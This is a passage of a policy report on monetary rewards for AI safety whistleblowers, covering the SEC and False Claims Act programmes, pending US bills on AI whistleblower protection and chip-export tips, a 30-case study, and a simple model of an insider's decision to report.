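# Monetary rewards for AI safety whistleblowers

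## How whistleblower rewards work and why AI laws lack them

A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Governments encourage whistleblowers through protection and rewards. Protection means legal rules against punishing whistleblowers, with remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. A reward is money paid for useful information, whether or not an employer retaliated. The United States has long paid rewards for reports of securities fraud and of fraud against the government. Several researchers and legislators now want to pay people inside AI companies who report dangerous or illegal conduct, but no known government programme does so specifically for AI safety. Most of the evidence about how rewards work therefore comes from other fields.

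The standard example is the whistleblower reward programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress created the programme in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

### One tip through the SEC programme

Suppose an accountant at a listed company notices that her employer is recording sales that never took place, and she reports it to the SEC. To be eligible for a reward, she must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC asks her about the matter. Her tip must also contain original information, meaning facts from her own knowledge or analysis that the SEC did not already have.

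SEC staff must then use what she sent. A tip can start an investigation or advance an existing one, and the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives examples of both. One whistleblower received about $2 million after alerting staff to a possible ongoing investment fraud, which led them to open a case. A group of whistleblowers shared about $12 million after meeting enforcement staff many times and helping to widen both the investigation and the charges. The SEC denies awards to claimants whose information its staff never received or used.

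If the case succeeds, the violator faces sanctions, which are fines or other money that an authority collects. In securities cases they often include the profits of the fraud with interest. The sanctions must total more than $1 million, or the accountant gets nothing. The SEC posts a public notice of each action that passes this threshold, and people who believe their information led to the action file claims. Staff issue a preliminary determination on each claim, and the commission makes the final order. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, the SEC made awards to 48 people and turned down 275.

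A successful claimant gets between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, and if several people qualify in one case, they split that share. On collections of $10 million, the accountant could expect $1 million to $3 million. She would probably get close to the maximum, because since December 2020 the SEC's rules have presumed the full 30 percent where the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the claimant. That presumption covers collections of up to roughly $16.7 million. In larger cases, the SEC considers how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can also reduce an award, as it did in fiscal 2025 eight times for unreasonable delay in reporting and four times because the claimant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

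The whistleblower then has to wait. The $1 million threshold is based on the sanctions in the judgment or order, but the award is based on what the SEC collects, and a company that committed fraud may have little money left. One whistleblower, whose final order came on September 30, 2025, had explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, pointed them to key witnesses and documents, and saved them a lot of time. The SEC paid no award because it hadn't collected any money in the case.

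The programme's accounts show the lag on a larger scale. All awards come from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress set up and which is financed by violators' payments. The fund paid whistleblowers $170.2 million in fiscal 2025, although the SEC granted only a little over $60 million in new awards that year. The total owed on unpaid awards fell by $104.9 million over the same period, so most of the cash must have gone towards awards granted in earlier years.

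An SEC award is a sanction-funded reward, meaning it is set as a percentage of the sanction that the report led to. Annual award totals therefore swing with the size of the sanctions. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) lists the awards alongside the monetary relief that the SEC obtained in its cases. The relief figures for 2024 to 2026 are adjusted. The 2026 figure, for example, excludes $235 million that counted as already satisfied in a separate case.

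| Fiscal year | Awards to whistleblowers | Monetary relief ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | $255 million | about $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | about $60 million | about $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | about $158 million | about $860 million |

The 2026 figures, which the SEC announced on November 10, 2026, cover 65 recipients in a year that brought about 26,000 tips. Jarvis (2026) reported that awards also rose at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. The SEC's recovery was late and uneven. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency rejected all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) reported that it then granted a single award of more than $50 million in April and another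 of $20 million in June. The April award alone made up almost a third of the year's $158 million total, so the average of about $2.4 million per recipient is a poor guide to what a typical recipient got, and an even poorer guide to what an insider deciding whether to report should expect.

Awards more than doubled in 2026. The National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) reports that sanctions fell to their smallest annual figure since at least fiscal 2018. Each year's awards come from cases that closed earlier, so a few more years of small sanctions would presumably shrink the awards too.

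### Suits on the government's behalf

An SEC whistleblower gives information to the agency, which decides whether to bring a case. Under the False Claims Act, the other big American reward law, the whistleblower files the lawsuit herself, in the name of the United States, against someone who has defrauded the government. This is called a *qui tam* action. If the government recovers money, she may receive part of it. *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026), from Senator Grassley's office, puts the total recovered for taxpayers since 1986, the year he strengthened the law, at about $85 billion. That figure is the amount the government recovered, not the amount whistleblowers received.

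Employees of AI companies can already use both routes, but only for certain kinds of wrongdoing. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the example of "AI washing", in which a firm overstates its use of AI to attract customers or investors. The SEC has settled such charges with two investment advisers. But suppose an engineer believes her company is about to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Unless the company has also lied about the model to investors or the government, she has no fraud to report and can't get a reward under either law.

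### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal bill written for such an engineer would protect her but pay her no reward. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. He introduced it because, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter current and former employees from talking to the federal government.

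The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, which includes far more than the few companies that train the most capable models. Whistleblowers may report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond to a serious danger. The Act lets them report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or a superior or colleague with authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list journalists.

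If her employer dismisses, demotes, threatens or blacklists her for it, she first complains to the Department of Labor. Should the department reach no final decision within 180 days, and the delay is not the result of her own bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A whistleblower who wins gets:

- her job back, with the seniority she would have had
- twice the back pay owed to her, with interest
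- compensatory damages, including her legal costs
- any other remedy that the department or the court finds appropriate

No employment contract can waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Double back pay compensates a whistleblower for retaliation, though it can be large enough to look like a reward. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year, the company fires her over her report, and she wins her case two years later. She has lost $600,000 in pay and recovers $1.2 million plus interest and damages. But the sum depends on her salary and her time out of work. It would be the same whether her report had averted a disaster or concerned a minor lapse, and she would have received nothing if the company had not retaliated. *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that backs the bill, treats the doubling as a substitute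 for the punitive damages that the bill omits. The extra money does seem meant to make retaliation expensive for the employer.

Even the bill's protections have gaps. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the most robust proposal of its kind so far but identifies three. First, the bill would void an agreement that silences a whistleblower but would not punish the company for imposing one. The SEC treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself and has obtained an $18 million penalty in one case. Second, the bill leaves out unpaid outside testers. Third, it does not settle what happens to equity, which makes up much of the pay at leading AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 when he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the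 company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. On the paper's reading, a court would have to decide whether the bill's remedies apply to a company that did take back such equity.

The three gaps they identify do not include the lack of rewards, even though Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. Supporters of the bill seem to accept it as a protection law and to debate how well it protects whistleblowers.

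According to the National Whistleblower Center, AI laws lack monetary awards because Congress typically adds them only when it passes standards for a whole industry, and it has passed none for AI. Dodd-Frank fits this pattern, since it rewrote the rules of finance and created the SEC programme in the same statute. Other laws fit less well. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron accounting scandal, set sweeping standards for public companies and protected their whistleblowers, but Congress did not add SEC rewards for them until eight years later. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers but does not set standards for an industry.

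Both reward laws give the whistleblower part of what a wrongdoer pays, which probably explains the lack of rewards in AI laws better than the habits of Congress do. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no fine for an AI company that ignores a danger. It prohibits only retaliation, and the proceeds of a retaliation case go to the victim. If the bill promised whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the sanction, many of the reports it protects would earn nothing because there would be no sanction. Industry standards matter to rewards because they usually come with penalties, which can fund a reward. Congress could also pay whistleblowers from public funds without waiting for standards, so the omission is a choice as well as a consequence of how the existing programmes work.

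### Where the bill stands

Congress has not passed the bill. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and Senator Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in its favour. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, also tried to pass nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues, writing in August, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also pointed to whistleblower protections in a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, but did not mention rewards in either the amendment or the draft.

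In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. On September 16, Senator Rand Paul had blocked Senator John Kennedy's request for unanimous consent on a bill requiring an emergency shutdown mechanism in advanced AI systems, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Grassley's attempt also failed, and on November 5 Legal 500 still listed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as pending.

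The industry-wide standards were no closer to becoming law. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that negotiations over a bipartisan safety bill had stalled and that senators might not even introduce one before the November election. The whistleblower bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

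## The proposals to pay AI insiders

On May 20, 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The bill has got further in Congress than Senator Grassley's bill to protect people who report on AI models. Two researchers have proposed a programme to reward reports of breaches of AI regulations more generally, based partly on the histories of 30 whistleblowers. They also suggest that whistleblowers could help countries check whether others are keeping to international agreements on AI.

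### A tip about smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls but often doesn't know who is breaking them. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which supports the Act, gives the example of the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The scheme was discovered only when an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip and identified TSMC as the maker.

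Suppose a shipping clerk at a server distributor notices that a customer in Malaysia is relabelling servers full of restricted chips and sending them on to China. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, in the version the US Senate passed, would offer money for such information. It gives the Commerce Department 120 days from enactment to open a secure online portal for reports. The clerk could report a shipment before it leaves. She could also report anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the department could require her name before paying her. Foreigners could claim the money too. The Act excludes federal employees who report as part of their job and anyone on any of three government blacklists, including the main list of people under US sanctions.

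The department would have 60 days to decide whether her report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. There is no fixed deadline for finishing the investigation. The original bill, the US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), gave officials 180 days to finish unless the investigation was particularly complex, and required them to update the whistleblower every 30 days. Under the version that passed, officials are to investigate urgently and within a "reasonable amount of time", with updates every 90 days. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a statement from the office of Senator Mike Rounds, the bill's Republican sponsor, still gives the 30-day interval. The clerk might not learn much from the updates, because officials can leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, including whether there is one.

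If the case ends in a fine, she could receive between 10 and 30 percent of what the government collects, the same range as at the SEC. The department would set the share based on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful her information was. People who report jointly would split an award equally. The IAPS brief mentions a minimum penalty of $1 million, like the SEC's, but the Senate's text contains none, so even a fine of $400,000 could bring her $40,000 to $120,000. Under that text, the department "may" pay an award, which suggests that a whistleblower could meet every condition and still have no right to the money.

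Awards could be far higher in large cases, since BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. If the relabelled servers were worth $10 million, the largest possible fine would be $20 million and the clerk's award would be $2 million to $6 million. IAPS estimates that the Huawei case, over which TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, could have led to an award of $300 million. That would be the maximum share of a very unusual fine. Since fiscal 2011, the median annual total of civil and criminal penalties for export violations has been $29 million. If whistleblowers had prompted all those penalties, their awards would have come to between $2.9 million and $8.7 million in a median year.

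The Act is less clear about a tip that stops a shipment. Its opening provision offers rewards for information that leads to a fine or forfeiture of the violator's property, but its provisions on eligibility and award size refer only to fines. Officials can fine someone for an attempted violation, so the clerk might still be paid if they caught the servers at the port. If they seized the servers and fined nobody, the Act has no formula for her award.

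The whistleblower's job would have much the same protection as under Grassley's bill, except that she could go straight to federal court if her employer retaliated.

### A fund filled by fines

Awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund in the Treasury. When a case began because of a whistleblower's information or depended on it, the fine would go into the fund, which would pay the award and help cover the programme's running costs. An award could be at most 30 percent of the fine, so the fund should normally be able to pay it. At the end of each year, any money beyond the estimated awards still owed would go to the Treasury's general fund. The original bill did not reserve money for those awards, so the transfer could have emptied the fund while whistleblowers were waiting to be paid.

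The programme could be slow to pay for itself. IAPS expects BIS's fairly steady income from penalties to build up the fund within a year or two. Under the US Senate's text, however, only fines from whistleblower cases would go into the fund, which excludes most of the penalties BIS already collects. The fund would receive nothing until officials had investigated a tip, imposed a fine and collected it. Until then, BIS would have to run the programme out of its existing budget, which was $191 million in fiscal 2025. Congress did raise BIS's funding by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, and the bureau plans to hire more agents.

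Once the fund has paid all outstanding awards, BIS could spend what remains on enforcing export controls generally. IAPS recommends removing this option because it would give the bureau a reason to pursue unjust penalties to raise revenue. The Senate kept the option, although the transfer at the end of each year limits how much BIS could accumulate.

### Collecting from resellers abroad

The Act's main weakness is that an award depends on the violator's ability to pay. Chip smuggling often involves small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to enforce a penalty against a company with no presence in the United States, and a small reseller may be unable to pay even then.

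The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. If a reseller's employee reported a diversion of that size, BIS could fine the reseller $200 million, which in theory would earn the employee $20 million to $60 million. If BIS could recover only $1 million, the employee would get at most $300,000.

An award also requires a US fine. In March 2025, Singaporean authorities acted on an anonymous tip and arrested three people for smuggling AI servers worth $390 million. IAPS takes the case as evidence that insiders are willing to come forward. But the tipster would presumably receive no award under the Act if only Singapore punished the smugglers.

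IAPS defends the programme by noting that the major server builders and distributors typically have their headquarters in the United States, and that foreign companies often have assets or business partners there. BIS already collects penalties from many violators. This probably makes the programme worth having, but the best-paid tips will be about large, solvent companies, and the people who know most about a front company may gain less from reporting it.

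Some AI insiders can already seek a reward from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that deals with financial crime. Its whistleblower programme covers money laundering and sanctions violations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has encouraged people to report export violations to FinCEN. But FinCEN can pay only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so a civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count. The programme also doesn't cover export violations that have no clear link to money laundering or sanctions.

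### What the House has done

The Office of Representative Tom Kean, Jr. (2025) announced the House version of the bill on December 3, 2025. Kean is a New Jersey Republican, and his co-sponsors come from both parties. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026), the committee approved an amended text by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026. At the same meeting, it voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill that would increase civil penalties for export violations. Higher penalties would increase rewards, at least where the violator could pay.

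The Senate passed its version a month later by unanimous consent. The latest entry on wtfvote.us's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, is "Held at the desk", which means the House has received the bill but has not referred it to a committee. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a law firm's article on whistleblower.law, still described the bill as pending in the House on June 11. No House vote on either version is known.

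Like Grassley's bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act will lapse unless both chambers pass the same text before the current Congress ends. Adding it to the annual defence bill might be quicker. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on November 11 that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. The Act was not among them, though the article did not list everything in the defence bill.

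Even if the Act becomes law, it will pay only for reports of export violations. It covers chips and all other sensitive technology under these export controls, but not unsafe AI development. An engineer who discovered that her company had skipped its safety tests or was about to release a dangerous model could not claim a reward unless someone had also broken the export rules.

### A reward programme for AI regulation

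Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose a central office for the whole AI industry that would receive tips, investigate them and reward the people who sent them. It could cover domestic AI regulations as well as export controls. The office could pay an insider for reporting her company, provided that the law made the company's conduct a violation.

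The reward would be a percentage of the sanction. Beri and Baker start from the SEC's 10 to 30 percent and suggest a higher share for AI, unless the sanctions are large enough to make up the difference. They argue that economic theory favours larger rewards where violators gain more from breaking the law and whistleblowers lose more by reporting it. An AI company could gain a great deal from a shortcut that breaks the rules, and an employee who reports it may give up a very well-paid career in a small industry where people know one another. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

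They also require the reward to be smaller than the sanction. If a company faced a $10 million fine and the whistleblower's reward was $12 million, the company and an employee could agree to break the law, report it, pay the fine and share the $2 million profit. A fine-insured bounty would reach this limit by giving the whole fine to the person who reports the violation, with insurance guaranteeing payment.

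Beri and Baker also suggest that auditors might receive smaller rewards than other whistleblowers, because finding violations is already their job. They advise governments to consider introducing the programme gradually, for instance by adding one law at a time, since companies might cite a very generous scheme as an argument against other regulation, such as mandatory audits.

### The 30 cases

Beri and Baker collected their own evidence on 30 whistleblowers, whom they chose at random from lists of notable cases on Wikipedia and on the website of the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards. They marked an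 answer as unclear when they couldn't settle it from the sources, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 people definitely suffered retaliation and another three may have, which gives a range of 57 to 67 percent.

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at an organisation with tens of thousands of employees. At least 90 percent were insiders, and most of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Fraud and safety violations were the most common wrongdoing. The wrongdoing was still going on in four out of five cases, so a report had a chance of stopping it.

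Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone to someone outside it. Employers fired 20 to 30 percent of them unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, although 17 to 30 percent ended up better off. Erin Brockovich, who exposed the energy company Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million as part of her fee from the settlement.

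Beri and Baker also recorded what encouraged each person to report and what might have put them off:

| Factor | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encouraged reporting** | | | |
| Moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Hope of social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| **Discouraged reporting** | | | |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
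| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |

Moral concern thus appeared in at least 87 percent of cases and money in 27 percent. Beri and Baker define a financial motive broadly. Of the eight people with such a motive, five could hope for money from outside their organisation, such as a reward under the False Claims Act. Five could expect some gain from their own employer, as an internal auditor might for uncovering a problem, so two had both motives. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

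### What the cases can support

These figures don't show how well rewards work. Everyone in the sample reported wrongdoing and eventually succeeded, so the sample leaves out the people rewards are meant for, those who knew about similar wrongdoing and kept quiet. The 87 percent figure shows that those who spoke up usually had a moral motive, but the colleagues who stayed silent may have felt just as strongly and had more to lose. Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation and tried to record information about the silent colleagues, but it was too limited to publish.

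Few people in the sample could have expected a reward, since by Beri and Baker's count only four used a legal process that might have paid them. One of the four, John Barnett, filed a retaliation complaint, which could have compensated him for his losses but not rewarded him for information. The other three sued under the False Claims Act, and two of them won. Beri and Baker reasonably conclude that the modest role of money in their sample is not evidence against rewards. For the same reason, it also provides little support for rewards.

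Choosing famous cases probably makes money look less important than it is. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission keep their whistleblowers' identities secret, so someone who collects an award is unlikely to appear on a public list. Only four people in the sample sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to how they chose the cases.

Beri and Baker take the range for their recommended percentage from the SEC and the argument for exceeding it from economic theory. The percentage doesn't come from the 30 cases, which offer no way to compare what people did when offered 10 percent with what they did when offered 30 or 50. Beri and Baker base the claim that rewards encourage reporting at all on a 2023 review of experiments and on the SEC programme's record. They put the penalties recovered through that programme between 2010 and 2023 at more than $4 billion, but this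 total doesn't show how much the SEC would have recovered without paying whistleblowers. IAPS is more cautious and calls the programme's effect on lawbreaking understudied, but it cites research suggesting that the programme has reduced fraud in financial reporting and deterred insider trading.

A common worry about rewards is that they could weaken the moral motives that drive most whistleblowers. According to Beri and Baker, experiments on this have had mixed results. They also cite a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical industry whistleblowers, all of whom had sued under the False Claims Act and so stood to receive a share of the proceeds. The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People tend to describe their own motives generously, but the study suggests that people can still see their decision as a moral one when they might receive a large payment.

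The sample is better evidence for improving how an office handles tips. Of the 17 whistleblowers whose expectations were clear, 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report. A larger reward percentage would do little to reassure them if the office had too few staff to read their tips. Beri and Baker therefore recommend adequate funding, and note complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year. They also suggest an advice service, partly because employees at AI companies may find it hard to tell whether a model still in development will break a rule on high-risk systems.

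The recommendation also depends on sanctions, which Beri and Baker say must be large enough to cancel out what a company gains by breaking the rules.

### Plans that stop at protection

Little other research is specifically about AI whistleblower policy. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to designing it, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

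Some broader plans for AI regulation give whistleblowers a role without emphasising payment. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system for the most capable AI models based on US aircraft certification. A developer would need a regulator's permission before training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on requirements and on experiments to test them, and the developer could release the model only if it met those requirements.

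The first difficulty the report lists is that a company might use a model without approval, for instance inside its own offices. Employees would be well placed to notice this. The executive summary calls for stronger federal whistleblower protections by the time an approval system begins, but it doesn't mention rewards. Such a system could make rewards easier to introduce. Training or using a model without approval would be a clear violation, and if the law set a substantial fine for it, the regulator could pay the whistleblower from the fine.

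According to Legal 500, the groups that endorse Grassley's bill include the Government Accountability Project and the Center for AI Policy. The bill's endorsers have also supported whistleblower protection on its own, but they don't necessarily oppose rewards.

### Breaches of international agreements

Beri and Baker also see a use for whistleblowers if countries agree to limit AI development. Suppose several governments promise not to train models above a certain size until they have better safety methods. Each would gain on its rivals if it secretly carried on while the others kept the promise. An international whistleblower programme would make cheating riskier by increasing the chance that someone inside the secret project would expose it.

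Beri and Baker recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers in general but don't explain how rewards would work under an international agreement. If the agreement required each country to pass a national law fining companies that exceeded the limit, a whistleblower could receive part of the fine, as SEC whistleblowers do. That method would fail if the government was running the secret project, because it would be very unlikely to fine itself and reward the person who exposed it. The other members would probably have to offer an appropriated reward, paid from public money set aside in advance. They would also have to agree on who would contribute and who would judge the evidence.

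Such a whistleblower would need more than money. Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, two of the best-known people in Beri and Baker's sample, leaked American government secrets anonymously and were both identified. A scientist who exposed a secret project in a more repressive country might face worse, and if they could never safely go home, a new place to live might matter more to them than the size of the reward. For AI whistleblowers abroad, Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which allow people who help American law enforcement to enter the United States. They also recommend witness protection for anyone who faces threats of violence.

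The table compares the proposals with Grassley's bill.

| Proposal | Who could claim | What they would report | Payment | Source of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Individuals of any nationality, with some exclusions | Export control violations | 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected | Fines from whistleblower cases | Passed by the Senate in May 2026; no known House vote |
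| AI whistleblower office (Beri and Baker) | Whistleblowers generally, though auditors might receive less | Breaches of AI regulations | 10 to 30 percent of the sanction or more, but less than the whole | Sanctions on violators | Research proposal |
| International whistleblower programme (Beri and Baker) | Not specified | Breaches of international AI agreements | Not specified | Not specified | Brief suggestion |
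| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to serious dangers | No reward; double back pay and damages after retaliation | The employer that retaliated | Pending in the Senate |

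## How large a reward an AI insider would need

Ten to 30 percent of a fine can be very large or almost nothing, depending on the fine, so an insider can't decide whether to risk reporting from the percentage alone. She also needs some idea of what she could lose and how likely she is to be paid.

### The decision to report

As a simple model, suppose a person reports when

qR + M > C

where q is the chance that she gets a reward, R is the size of the reward, M is the value in dollars that she places on doing the right thing, and C is the personal loss she expects. The product qR is the reward she can expect on average. Few people would write this down before calling a lawyer, but some supporters of rewards think of whistleblowers in roughly this way. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) describes them as "rational economic actors" and argues that stronger incentives radically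 increase the number of people willing to report crime.

A hypothetical engineer expects reporting to cost her $2 million, thinks she has a one in ten chance of a reward, and places no value on doing right. With C = $2 million, q = 0.1 and M = 0, the reward must exceed $2 million ÷ 0.1, or $20 million. A programme that paid her 30 percent of what it collected from her employer would have to collect about $67 million to give her that much, and one that paid 10 percent would have to collect $200 million.

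The SEC's record suggests that one chance in ten is a reasonable estimate. In fiscal 2024 the agency received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, or roughly one award for every 530 tips, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. An engineer with documents would have much better odds than the average tipster, but the SEC turned down about 85 percent of the claimants it ruled on in fiscal 2025, and those people were claiming a share in cases that had already succeeded.

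The table shows how other changes affect the engineer's answer.

| Change to the example | The reward must exceed |
|---|---|
| No change | $20 million |
| She values doing right at $1 million | $10 million |
| The reward takes five years to arrive | $32 million |
| She reports anonymously, which cuts her expected loss to $500,000 | $5 million |
| She reports anonymously, but this also halves her chance of a reward | $10 million |

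If she valued doing right at more than $2 million, she would report without a reward. A reward therefore doesn't affect whether the most committed people report. It matters for people who care about doing right but not enough to accept the whole loss.

The figure for delay assumes she would accept $1 now instead of $1.10 in a year. A five-year wait may not be extreme, given how slowly the SEC programme pays.

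Anonymity reduces C because a company can't punish someone it can't identify. The table assumes a one in four chance that the insider's employer works out who she is. Anonymity may also reduce q, because investigators could find an anonymous source harder to question, although a lawyer can pass messages between them.

Companies can also identify anonymous sources. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, collected 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In one case, OpenAI's security team reportedly used a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents to work out which employees had seen information that was leaked to the press. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. If only five people knew about a failed safety test, though,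 a company could probably find the source without such a tool.

The model also leaves out the fear of ruin. Suppose the $2 million is 85 percent of everything the engineer's family owns, and each doubling of their wealth matters equally to her. This is a common way to represent caution. If she were certain to lose the $2 million and had a one in ten chance of a reward, the reward would have to exceed $60 trillion. With an even chance, she would need a little over $15 million. These figures are too high because they ignore what she could still earn. But they suggest that a programme could often do more by improving the odds of payment or reducing the loss than by offering a larger reward.

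### What AI staff stand to lose

Recent pay figures make a loss of $2 million look plausible. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff on average that year and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each. Of this, £87 million was salaries and £168 million was shares, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, which summarises a Guardian article. The average per employee the year before was £1.1 million.

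Stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee at OpenAI when it had roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that this was 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies before they went public. A few very large packages probably raise OpenAI's average, since Meta has offered some senior researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. But safety staff can also earn a lot. OpenAI advertised its Head of Preparedness job, which deals with AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

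Suppose an engineer earns $2 million a year and a damaged career would cost her two years' pay, or $4 million. Reporting harmed the careers of about half the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. At that rate, her expected loss is $2 million, and she would need a reward of about that size to offset it. This is only a rough guide. The figure would be several times higher for a senior researcher and far lower for a contractor who checks a model's answers for an hourly wage.

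Equity adds to the loss because it usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages, and someone who leaves early normally gives up the rest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over fears about AI safety. He had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. No programme offered him a reward, so in the terms of the model his M must have exceeded his C. He also still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear. He gave a public warning rather than reporting wrongdoing, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

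An insider could also lose money on shares that have vested. If she owns $10 million of her employer's stock and her report lowers its price by 10 percent, she loses $1 million even if nobody retaliates. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's valuation, but most of his former colleagues presumably do. The sums may soon grow, since Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026, and International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* cites reports of a possible valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. A listing would make it easier for staff to sell vested shares and depend less on one company, but selling before reporting could be insider trading for someone who already knew about serious hidden misconduct.

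The effect on an insider's career is harder to predict. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff criticise them and raise concerns about risk. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* found that two former OpenAI employees who signed it now work at Anthropic, and that Neel Nanda, who signed while at Google DeepMind, still leads a research team there. An AI researcher whom one company distrusts may be able to find work at a rival. But a letter about the industry is much less damaging to an employer than evidence of a specific violation. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI describes him as still unemployed.

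### OpenAI's exit agreements

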